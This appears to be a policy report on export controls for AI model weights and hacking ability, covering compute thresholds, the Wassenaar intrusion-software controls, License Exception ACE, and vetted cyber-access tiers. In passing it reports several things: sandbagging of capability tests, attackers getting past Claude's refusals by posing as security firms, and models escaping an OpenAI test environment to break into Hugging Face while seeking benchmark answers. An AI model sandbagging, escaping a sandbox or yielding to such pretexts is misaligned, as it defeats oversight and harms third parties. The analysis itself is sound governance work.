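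ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations for 22 months, and BIS's compute threshold could only rise. If the training compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of 3 a year, an ability that needed $10^{26}$ operations at the start needed about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ by the end, a third of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. At a factor of 6 a year, it needed about $4 \times 10^{24}$, or a tenth of Meta's total. Developers behind the frontier would not benefit this quickly if the leading developers kept their best methods secret.

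A regulator that lowers the threshold to keep up will catch many more companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected 165 models above $10^{25}$ operations by the end of 2028, twice as many as above $10^{26}$. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability may become less dangerous as society adapts to it, which is a reason to lower the threshold more slowly. In cyber, that adaptation depends on whether defenders have used the same ability to find and fix their own flaws.

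### The same weights with a bigger budget

Training fixes a model's weights, but the user decides how long the model works on a problem. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured the effect of this by giving models different token budgets on the same hacking tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a human expert roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert about 14 hours, although their weights, and therefore their training compute, had not changed.

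AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones, its 32-step cyber range, with fewer than 30 million tokens. In an earlier comparison of seven models on two ranges, AISI reported that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent and required no particular technical skill from the operator. Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

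Extra run time probably helps more in hacking than in most fields because the model can tell whether an attack worked and try again if it failed. AISI saw no gain from going beyond the usual budget on a set of health questions, which give no such feedback.

Training still matters. AISI found that, with a budget fixed at 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a budget 100,000 times larger. More compute at run time can improve a model somewhat below the threshold, but it probably cannot make a weak model as capable as a frontier one.

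A regulator could try to count the computing used to run a model as well as the computing used to train it. The same paper objects that the threshold would then depend on how someone uses the model. This is a bigger problem for an export control, because the exporter would have to know how much computing the recipient will use years later.

Tools around the model have a similar effect. A program that lets a model run code, look things up and correct its mistakes can make it much more useful to an attacker. Heim and Koessler cite estimates from 2023 that such tools, together with fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model trained with $10^{25}$ operations could then perform like one trained with between $5 \times 10^{25}$ and $2 \times 10^{26}$. Those estimates are old and are not specific to hacking.

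### Specialized models and safeguards

A single compute threshold also applies regardless of what a model is good at. Hooker notes that models built for code typically need less compute than general ones. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models generally did better on a programming benchmark than their overall ability would predict, and worse on one that involves images. These comparisons suggest that a smaller model could also lead in hacking, but none of them includes a model built for hacking.

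Specializing an existing model adds little to its total training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts fine-tuning at typically less than 1 percent of the original training compute. A developer could adapt a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations to hacking and still be below a threshold of $10^{26}$.

One remedy is a lower threshold for specialized models, such as the $10^{23}$ operations that a 2023 US executive order set for models trained mainly on biological data. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data to just under half of the training data. A cyber version would be even harder to draft, because models learn much of what they need for hacking from ordinary code, and nearly every general model is trained on it.

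Training compute doesn't measure safeguards either. Hooker gives the example of two models with the same operation count, only one of which has had safety training. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, are close to a real case. Ignoring safeguards is a serious defect in a rule about who may use a service, but it matters much less in a control on weights, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. A weight control should arguably treat two such models alike.

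### Could a rule test for hacking ability instead?

An alternative is to require a license for the weights of any model that scores above a set level on hacking tests. This would cover a small model specialized in hacking and exclude a huge model that is poor at it, but it would be much harder to administer.

Either developers or outside testers could run the tests. Developers know their models best, and OpenAI did give GPT-6 Astra the company's highest cyber rating. But that rating did not automatically trigger an export license requirement. If it had, OpenAI would have had a reason to prefer a lower rating. Outside testers have less of a stake in the result, but they need access to the model. Competent testers can also disagree, as Irregular and OpenAI did over Astra.

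Heim and Koessler note that a developer can estimate compute before training but can test a model only once it exists. By the time it is tested, a thief may have had weeks to take the weights. A single test is also not enough, since a model can improve between versions, as AISI saw with Mythos Preview.

A developer that wanted a low score could choose tests that its model does badly on, leave the model's refusals switched on, or train it to fail on a known benchmark. Heim and Koessler also mention sandbagging, in which a developer or the model itself deliberately underperforms. The least conspicuous method would be to allow the model few tokens per task. If a rule required a license for any model that reliably completes eight-hour hacking tasks, then on AISI's figures the best models would be exempt if tested with 2.5 million tokens per task and controlled if tested with 50 million.

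A workable rule would probably use both measures, as Heim and Koessler recommend, with compute deciding who must be tested and the test deciding which weights need a license. For example, it could provide that:

1. A developer must submit any unpublished model that took more than $10^{25}$ operations, or that it fine-tuned or distilled from a controlled model.
2. A government laboratory tests the model with its safeguards disabled, on tasks that the developer has not seen, and raises the token budget until the score stops improving or reaches a stated maximum.
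3. The weights need a license if the model completes eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time at the largest budget.
4. Until the laboratory reports, the developer treats the weights as controlled.
5. The government may call in a model below the compute line if it has evidence of unusual hacking ability.

The numbers are illustrative, but each provision addresses a weakness described above. The fourth addresses the delay before test results, and the fifth addresses small specialized models. The EU AI Act already has a provision similar to the fifth. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* notes that distillation could keep a capable model under $10^{25}$ operations, but that the Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other technical indicators.

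Such a rule would need constant upkeep. AISI has already run short of hard tasks once, so the laboratory would have to keep writing new ones and keep them secret. The rule would also be difficult to apply to foreign developers. The United States can make a very rough estimate of a foreign company's training compute from the chips the company has bought, but it would need the company's cooperation to test a closed model with its safeguards off.

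## What did the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software achieve?

Export controls applied to hacking tools long before they applied to model weights. In December 2013, the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement added items connected with "intrusion software" to their common control list. The United States agreed to the change but took eight years to bring its own version into force.

The states acted after reports that Western companies were selling spyware to repressive governments. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found FinFisher, a product of the company Gamma, in emails sent to Bahraini activists. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* gives FinFisher as an example of the products the new control affected, because its operator can run commands on someone else's computer. The control began as a British proposal. Omanovic (2013), writing for the campaign group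 Privacy International in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*, quotes the proposal as targeting "offensive cyber tools". The entries therefore had to both protect dissidents and limit cyber attacks, goals that don't always involve the same software.

Wassenaar had 41 participating states at the time, according to BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). India became the 42nd on 8 December 2017 (Wassenaar Arrangement, *India becomes 42nd WA Participating State*, 2017). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, still counted 42 at the end of 2023.

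### What the entries cover

Software must meet two conditions to count as intrusion software. First, it must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". These include sandboxing, which confines a program to a small part of the computer, and address space layout randomization (ASLR), which places the parts of a program at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are.

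Second, the software must extract or change data on a device, change the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program runs instructions supplied from outside, or do both. Spyware that hides from antivirus software and copies messages meets both conditions. So does an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) built to get past ASLR and make a browser run the attacker's commands.

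The definition of intrusion software leaves out debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (programs that run several operating systems on one machine), copy-protection software, and software for tracking or recovering a company's devices.

The states controlled the things people use to make and run intrusion software, but not the software itself. The table gives the current wording of the main US entries, with invented examples.

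| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ECCN 4A005 | Systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software | A server, sold to a police force, that manages infected phones |
| ECCN 4D004 | Software specially designed or modified for the same purposes | The program an officer uses to infect a phone and give it orders |
| ECCN 4E001.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | An unpublished explanation of how to get past ASLR |

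Two more provisions, 4D001.a and 4E001.a, cover software and technology for making the items in the first two rows.

The drafters chose this structure because defenders routinely send one another samples of malicious code, and a control on the code itself would have made that illegal without a license. Experts involved in the negotiations told Just Security, a legal forum, that they wanted to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs, and did not mean to control exploits that researchers use for legitimate purposes.

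### Why researchers thought it covered their work

Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's browser and writes an exploit to show that the flaw is dangerous. Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, said in Engadget's *Weaponizing code* (2015) that he and his colleagues could not claim a vulnerability exists without a working exploit. Her exploit is intrusion software, which the controls do not cover, so she may send it to Germany without a license.

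She then writes a script that produces a version of the exploit for each release of the browser, so the company can check which are vulnerable. ECCN 4D004 covers the script because it generates intrusion software. Under the 2013 text, ECCN 4E001.c also covers her private notes on how she got past ASLR, because they are technology for developing intrusion software. The company probably needs the notes and the script more than the finished exploit. Yet the EAR excludes published material, so she could post all of it on a public website without a license. The rule would therefore have made it easier to disclose the flaw to everyone, including attackers, than to report it privately to the company that could fix it.

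*Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) argues that software engineering advances by automation, as tools take over work that people once did by hand. It concludes that controlling the tools that generate or operate a kind of software stops progress in understanding that software, even if the software itself is uncontrolled.

Their best example is automatic exploit generation. A large program contains many bugs, most of which an attacker cannot use. A tool that tries to build an exploit for each bug shows developers which ones to fix first. An earlier draft of the paper (Bratus, Locasto and Shubina, 2014) also gave the example of compilers for return-oriented programming, an attack technique that strings together fragments of code already in the target. Early defenses assumed that attackers would have to find the fragments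 by hand. Software makers understood how weak those defenses were only after researchers built compilers that found the fragments automatically. Such compilers clearly fall within the controlled category.

Other examples in the paper are less convincing. Bratus and colleagues say that Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and changes what a running program does, fits the definition. Developers use it to debug software and to patch it without a restart. But the definition also requires that software be designed to avoid detection or defeat a protection. They argue that a tool for patching a running program has to search memory for parts that ASLR has moved, which literally defeats ASLR. A licensing officer could fairly answer that nobody designed the tool for that purpose. The uncertainty still burdened exporters, who have to make that judgment themselves.

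Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, which is roughly software designed to send out data without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user or administrator. This definition suits a control meant to protect dissidents, because spyware has to send the data it collects to someone. But it would miss software that wipes a hospital's disks or shuts down a power station, since an attacker can do both without taking any data. That makes it a poor model for a control on offensive cyber capability in general.

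### The US proposal of 2015

The European Union adopted the 2013 changes in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015). BIS proposed a strict version on 20 May 2015. It would have required a license for every destination except Canada, with almost no license exceptions beyond exports for the US government. BIS promised favorable review for some recipients, such as most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and the governments of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It proposed a presumption of denial for products that had or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence). Applicants would have had to hand over parts of their source code if BIS asked.

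BIS also confirmed the researchers' reading of the text. It wrote that the entries included penetration testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks and find weaknesses, and that the controlled technology included "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers and network-capable devices." The negotiators had described surveillance systems to Just Security, and they may not have meant to cover such research, but the national agency responsible for applying the text concluded that it did.

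BIS received almost 300 comments. According to its later summary in *Information Security Controls* (2021), commenters mainly objected that the entries were too broad and poorly described, that licensing would burden legitimate transactions, and that the control on technology could cripple security research. Microsoft argued that license reviews would slow the response to security problems. Bratus (2015) wrote in his comment that the explanations BIS published with the proposal did not resolve the entries' breadth or vagueness. Supporters of the control had also seen the danger of overreach, which Privacy International's *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* calls one of the major dangers of controlling surveillance systems.

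It is hard to tell how much research the wording prevented. RCE Security, a personal blog, describes a student who felt unable to publish his dissertation in full because the definitions were unclear. This is only one anecdote, and a slightly odd one, because the EAR does not restrict publication. But a student can't be expected to know that, and he may have been subject to another country's law. Most of the harm predicted in the United States could not occur because BIS did not put the 2015 proposal into force.

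### The 2017 amendments and the 2021 rule

The US government went back to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the international text, though BIS could have rewritten only its own rule. Wassenaar's member states published three significant changes in December 2017.

In the controls on intrusion software, the Wassenaar states replaced the broad phrase "operation or delivery of, or communication with" with "command and control, or delivery". They excluded software that only provides updates with the permission of the system's owner. They also added a note that exempts technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

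The note's exemption would have partly helped the researcher in Boston. She may now send her notes to the German company, because vulnerability disclosure means sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. The exemption does not cover sharing her notes with a fellow researcher who has no part in the repair. It also applies only to technology, so it does not cover her script, which is software. The word "generation" stayed in ECCN 4D004, the software entry.

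BIS issued its new rule in October 2021 and, after a 45-day postponement, put it into force on 7 March 2022. License Exception ACE allows most of the trade that the entries still cover, usually including the script, to proceed without an individual license. By the time the rule took effect, European companies had spent more than seven years under a control that their American competitors did not face, even though one of the stated benefits of a common list is that companies in all member states compete on equal terms.

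### Evidence that the controls changed anything

BIS predicted a very small effect. It expected 170 additional license applications a year at 29.6 minutes each, for a total paperwork cost of $2,520. BIS based 120 of these on a count of 2020 shipments in existing categories, most of which cover many other computer and telecommunications products. The other 50 were for the new intrusion software entries.

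BIS had no trade data for the new entries, so it did not arrive at the 50 by counting hacking tools. It took the value of all US exports of telecommunications, computer and information technology services in 2019, assumed that 12.1 percent of it was subject to license requirements, and estimated an average shipment at $40,000. That implies

$$\frac{\$55.657 \text{ billion} \times 0.121}{\$40{,}000} \approx 168{,}000 \text{ shipments}$$

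BIS then estimated that 0.03 percent of them, or 50, would need a license. Nothing in the calculation is specific to hacking tools. The figure is good evidence that BIS expected the rule to be narrow, but it doesn't measure how many sales the rule stopped.

License statistics could not settle that question either. A count of licenses granted and refused leaves out sales that companies never attempted, sales from a branch in another country, and sales by exporters who ignored the law. It also leaves out exports under ACE, which require no application. Some hacking tools with encryption functions stay in the older encryption entries, so a count under ECCN 4D004 would miss them. There is no baseline because no government counted these items separately before controlling them. A low number of refusals could mean the control deterred bad sales, or that officials approved nearly everything.

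The control's effects are easier to see in individual companies. Hacking Team, based in Milan, sold spyware to police forces and intelligence services. The Italian government applied the new control and gave the company a broad authorization to export to dozens of countries. In July 2015 an intruder published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers had included the security services of Sudan and Ethiopia. Italy withdrew the authorization in 2016, and the company then had to apply for each sale outside the European Union. The scandal had made Italian officials more willing to use the control, though its legal text had not changed.

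The FinFisher case is better evidence for the control. In 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without the required license. The companies were already insolvent. Without the license requirement, the prosecutors would have had nothing to charge, though the charges came too late to help anyone the software had been used against.

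A control list can do little to stop sales that the exporting government approves of, as Israel's case shows. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but its export law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated", according to New America's *A Guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*, so new entries apply there at once. Israel's defense ministry still licensed NSO Group to export its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

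In November 2021, about two weeks after it issued the new rule, BIS put NSO Group and another Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List. Exporters need a license to send items subject to the EAR to anyone on that list. In July 2023 BIS added companies in Greece, Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia that were part of the Intellexa and Cytrox spyware group. Greece, Ireland and Hungary belong to Wassenaar and already had the intrusion software control in their law, but BIS evidently did not think their licensing was enough.

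An Entity List entry names a company, so officials do not have to define a hacking tool. It cuts the company off from American supplies and makes banks and investors wary, but it does not forbid the company from selling its products. The United States used it to punish sales that other governments had allowed or failed to stop.

The cases suggest that the control gave a legal tool to governments that wanted to restrict exports and had little effect on the others. But these cases are the best-known scandals, so they would not include sales that officials quietly refused.

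### Does the text already reach AI models?

A general-purpose model that can write exploits probably falls outside ECCN 4D004, because nobody "specially designed" it for that. The EAR's test for that term is whether an item, as a result of its development, has properties "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled function. A model writes exploits mostly with the same skills it uses to write and debug other programs.

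The answer could be different for a specialized model. ECCN 4D004 covers software "modified" to generate intrusion software, as well as software designed to do so. A company that fine-tunes a general model to find flaws and produce working exploits has arguably modified it in this sense. Bratus and colleagues worried in 2014 about tools for automatic exploit generation, which did the same job by other methods, and the 2017 amendments left those tools covered. The case for coverage is stronger if the company adds a program that delivers the exploits and sends commands to the infected machines. This is an inference from the wording, and BIS could rule otherwise.

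One obstacle to applying these controls to model weights is that ECCN 4D004 covers software, while BIS classified weights as technology when it created ECCN 4E091. If weights are technology, the relevant provision is ECCN 4E001.c, which covers technology for developing intrusion software. That provision fits weights awkwardly because technology in the EAR means information, such as a manual or a design, and nobody can learn to write an exploit by reading a file of weights.

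The entries are a worse fit for an autonomous hacking agent, meaning a model that carries out an attack by itself. If its developer trained it to avoid detection and copy data, the agent could count as intrusion software. The entries do not control intrusion software itself, so they would not restrict the agent's export, but the much simpler program that sends it instructions would need a license or an exception. The drafters assumed that the valuable part of an attack system was the platform around the malicious code, which was reasonable for FinFisher.

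The entries might also cover a model's answers. If a foreign user asks a hosted model for an unpublished way around ASLR and gets one, the provider may have exported technology for developing intrusion software without transferring the weights. This resembles the narrower reading that Mayer Brown put forward of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, in which the concern was the model's output. The exploit itself would still be uncontrolled, so the user could lawfully receive working code but not an explanation of it.

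Commerce does not seem to have considered these entries an adequate control on models. BIS wrote a separate entry for weights in 2025, and the 2026 letter invoked other provisions even though the intrusion software entries had been in force for four years. This is weak evidence about whether the entries cover models, because ACE would have let most foreign customers keep using the models even if the entries had applied.

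China, which is outside Wassenaar, has proposed more direct wording. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and evading detection, if it meets set thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. Exporters would also need a license for certain AI-assisted methods of discovering vulnerabilities. The proposal avoids the question of what a model was "specially designed" to do. But defenders also need to discover vulnerabilities in order to fix them, so the license requirement is open to the objection that American researchers made in 2015.

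### What carries over to weights

A control on weights avoids the worst drafting problem of the 2013 controls, because a file of weights is much easier to describe than an exploit. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in a review of the Wassenaar debate, concluded that many difficulties in defining cyber weapons remained unsolved. Exploit code can be a few lines long, and thousands of people write it. The developer of a model knows how many operations went into training it, and only a few companies have a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

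That advantage lasts only as long as the rule counts operations. A rule that covers weights because of their hacking ability has to define that ability, which brings back the old difficulty. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) argues that regulators like to judge a technology by what it can do because this saves them from judging anyone's purpose, but that this method fails for software. A test of hacking ability has the same limitation. It can measure whether a model finds flaws, but the result will be the same whether a hospital uses the model to check its systems or a criminal uses it to break into them.

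Export controls on model weights should harm defenders less than the 2015 proposal would have. That proposal would have required licenses for the exploits and techniques that security researchers exchange across borders every week, whereas hardly anyone needs to send a frontier model's weights abroad to report a bug. Controlling access to hosted models would come much closer to repeating the 2015 mistake, because foreign defenders use those models to find and fix flaws. Such a control could copy the 2017 note and exempt access for vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the start.

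The most important lesson for model weights is that the controls were slow to revise. The US proposal exposed faults in the 2013 text, but the amendments that corrected some of them came two and a half years later, and the United States took another four years to apply them. By AISI's figures, open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks in well under a year. Wassenaar has since become slower because Russian vetoes have blocked several additions to the control list, and SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have adopted those controls on their own. A flawed definition of intrusion software can still describe roughly the same kind of product after four years, but a compute threshold left uncorrected for that long would cover models that many more developers could by then afford to train.

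## Could rules about end users, such as License Exception ACE, work for AI models?

License Exception ACE, which BIS created when it adopted the Wassenaar controls, makes the license requirement for hacking tools depend mostly on who receives them. An American company can sell a penetration testing program to a private bank in Riyadh without a license, but it needs one to sell the same program to a Saudi ministry. A similar rule could work reasonably well for hosted models, because the developer can keep checking customers after giving them access. If the developer sells the weights themselves, it could do little more than check the buyer at the time of sale.

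### How ACE sorts recipients

The current terms are in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, part of the online edition of US federal regulations. An exporter can work through them in five steps:

1. Check the item. ACE covers the intrusion software entries and a second group for systems that tap a national or regional internet backbone and search the traffic for information about particular people.
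2. Check the destination. ACE is unavailable for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.
3. Check for a "government end user" of a country in Country Group D, which lists countries that raise security or weapons concerns or are under a US arms embargo. ACE is unavailable for these recipients, with two narrow exceptions.
4. Check where a private recipient is located. In subgroups D:1 (national security) and D:5 (arms embargo), both of which include China, ACE is available only for a "favorable treatment cybersecurity end user", for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or for a deemed export.
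5. Consider the use. ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use the item on someone's system or data without authorization.

BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirm that published tools and finished exploits need no exception. Many penetration testing products include encryption, so they fall under an older exception, ENC. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) explains that BIS added ACE's bar on unauthorized use to ENC in May 2022 to close a potential loophole.

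The favorable treatment end users are financial firms, insurers, civil health and medical institutions, and subsidiaries of US companies. "Government end user" is a broad term that includes people acting on a government's behalf, state research institutes, and airports or utilities in which a government holds at least 25 percent of the voting shares. In one of BIS's examples, an American training the security staff of a private company in a D:1 country needs a license because local officials and their consultants will attend. But the definition of "government end user" excludes favorable treatment end users, so a state-owned bank in Beijing can apparently receive intrusion tools under ACE.

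### Three cases

Suppose a Dutch bank wants to buy an American penetration testing platform that falls under ECCN 4D004. The Netherlands is not in Group D, so the seller can ship the platform without a license unless it has reason to suspect misuse. The bank's favorable status doesn't affect this sale, but it would matter for a sale to the bank's Shanghai branch, because ACE excludes most private recipients in China.

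A private researcher in China who reports a flaw to an American software company is a harder case. Sending the report is not a US export, because it travels into the United States. But the company may reply with a program that generates test exploits, so that the researcher can check the fix. ACE covers that reply only if it counts as vulnerability disclosure, and BIS's guidance says that the recipient must be responsible for fixing the flaw. Here the company is responsible for the fix, so a cautious company would apply for a license or not send the program. If the researcher works for a state institute, ACE is unavailable even if the reply counts as disclosure, because its exemption for disclosure does not extend to government end users in Group D.

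The Saudi interior ministry could not receive the platform under ACE even to respond to an attack on its own network. An Israeli ministry would also need a license, but Israel is on a second list, A:6, which qualifies it for the two exceptions in step 3. Under those exceptions, an American company may send tools to Israel's national incident response team and send Israeli police the digital traces of an attack on a bank or hospital. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* now puts only Israel and Taiwan on both lists.

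BIS moves countries between these groups for reasons that have little to do with hacking. In July 2026 it removed the United Arab Emirates from Group D to give it "enhanced favorable treatment", according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026). As a side effect, Emirati ministries are no longer excluded from ACE.

DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the exception "highly fact-specific" and says this limits its use to a narrow subset of transactions. That seems too pessimistic for sales to private companies in most of the world, for which the exporter only has to check for misuse. The description better fits sales to China, for which the exporter has to establish who owns the recipient, what it does and why it wants the item.

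### What would ACE do for weights?

If BIS applied the same terms to closed weights, a developer could sell a frontier model to the Dutch bank after checking who the bank was and what it planned to do. Only the exporter's knowledge "at the time of export" counts, so the developer would not have broken any rule if an employee copied the file a year later or an intruder stole it. The bank would need permission to pass the weights on to someone whom ACE excludes, but BIS could act only after it found out about the transfer.

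Hacking tools have the same weakness, but it matters less for them. An exploit loses much of its value once the software maker fixes the flaw, and a buyer often depends on the seller for new exploits. A model that can find new flaws remains useful after the old ones are fixed.

ACE's list of favorable recipients would also be too broad for weights. A Shanghai bank has an ordinary need for a penetration testing tool, and the tool has a fairly narrow purpose. Frontier weights would give the bank a general capability to attack other people's systems, and they would be stored where the Chinese state could demand a copy. License Exception AIA, in the AI diffusion rule, addressed this by excluding companies headquartered outside its list of partner destinations and by setting storage conditions. A workable end-user rule for weights would need similar storage conditions and inspections.

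### Checks on a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can check its customers, monitor them and close their accounts, so admitting the wrong customer is a less serious mistake.

ACE does not currently require any of this. In its guidance on hacking tools, BIS says that running penetration testing software for a foreign client from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the EAR does not control services. On that reasoning, a foreign customer's use of a hosted model needs neither a license nor an exception. Commerce took a different view in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, but no court ruled on it. The customer checks that developers ran in 2026 were mostly their own.

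In April 2026, Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to the launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June, from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organizations whose code many others depend on, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, lists NATO and ENISA among those admitted, although ENISA did not get Mythos 5 until September.

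By Anthropic's count, the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. But the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) objects that a closed group narrows the defensive benefit and makes it depend on a vendor's private decisions. It favors wider, monitored access for verified defenders.

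OpenAI was already moving that way. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided its program, Daybreak, into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for offensive testing. Anthropic moved closer to this approach in October, when it extended its *Cyber Verification Program* to Mythos models and divided the program into three tiers. The table gives the terms as of late 2026.

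| Tier | Who may apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Identity check, multi-factor login, access keys replaced every seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Evidence of offensive security work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government, authority to test critical systems |
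| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Identity check, and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls |

These conditions are stricter than ACE's about verifying customers. Under ACE, an exporter who sees no red flags can generally rely on what the buyer says. Anthropic asks penetration testing firms for evidence it can check, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. It also requires customers to let it retain data for monitoring unless they have an exemption. Both companies limit customers to systems they have permission to test.

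The lower tiers allow much less than the upper ones. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of them under ordinary access and 2.0 percent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialized model in Red, complied with 95.0 percent. The test used only requests that OpenAI wants to keep out of Blue, so it understates what Blue offers for routine defense. But in November, Blue customers still had only OpenAI's standard safeguards on both Astra models.

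### Misuse and wrongful exclusion

The best-documented failure began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model and kept using it, though not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. Anthropic said it was investigating possible access through a third-party vendor's environment. If they got in that way, they bypassed Anthropic's vetting staff without having to deceive them.

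There seems to be no public case of an approved customer using either company's program for an attack. This is only weak evidence that vetting works, because the programs are new and outsiders cannot see the logs.

Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In the summer of 2026, models with reduced cyber refusals escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that the models were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. An identity check would not have prevented the attack, because the user was OpenAI itself. Neither would ACE's test of what the exporter knows, because nobody intended the attack.

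Evidence of wrongful exclusion is mostly anecdotal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an applicant says he passed the outside identity check but could not get approval after four or five attempts. According to the reply he received, OpenAI could not explain individual results, and the program did not allow retries or appeals. The applicant thought the cause was a software bug. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Neither company appears to publish how many legitimate applicants it turns away, so outsiders cannot estimate the error rate.

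### Can attackers pass the checks?

The GTG-1002 operators got past Claude's refusals partly by claiming in their prompts to work for legitimate security firms. That claim alone would not get them into Anthropic's Red Team tier. A small firm without accreditation or similar proof has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and recent work for a client, among other things. These conditions would stop most improvised cover stories, but an intelligence service can set up a real security company and wait a year.

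Providers would then have to rely on monitoring, which is hardest in the tiers where it matters most. An authorized penetration test and a real intrusion can involve the same commands and differ only in whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic relies on in-house teams to confirm that they have this permission. A provider could instead demand technical proof, such as a code the customer places on the target network, much as website owners prove that they control a domain. This would not work for research on downloaded software, where the researcher attacks a copy on their own machine.

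Resellers create another gap, because the provider may never learn who the final user is. OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access or passing it on, and has a separate partner program for security companies that want to build its cyber models into their products. Anthropic lets approved firms use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet approve products in which the client can send prompts to the model. These sensible limits make the reseller responsible for its clients, but they also concentrate access in established companies.

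### Small firms and nationality

A new two-person security company looks suspicious under these checks because it may not have an accreditation or a year of trading history. Independent researchers can't apply for either company's offensive tiers. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some researchers say Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Legal protections for researchers can be just as narrow. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reports that a proposed defense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers.

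The usual reply to this objection is that most defenders need only the lower tier, which is quick to join. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to its lower tier, Defense Access, within two days, and the tier lets users check whether a reported flaw is real. That is enough for a hospital's security team, but not for an independent researcher who has to build a working exploit before a software company will take a report seriously. Providers could admit such researchers to the upper tier based on flaws they have already reported, with tighter limits on use.

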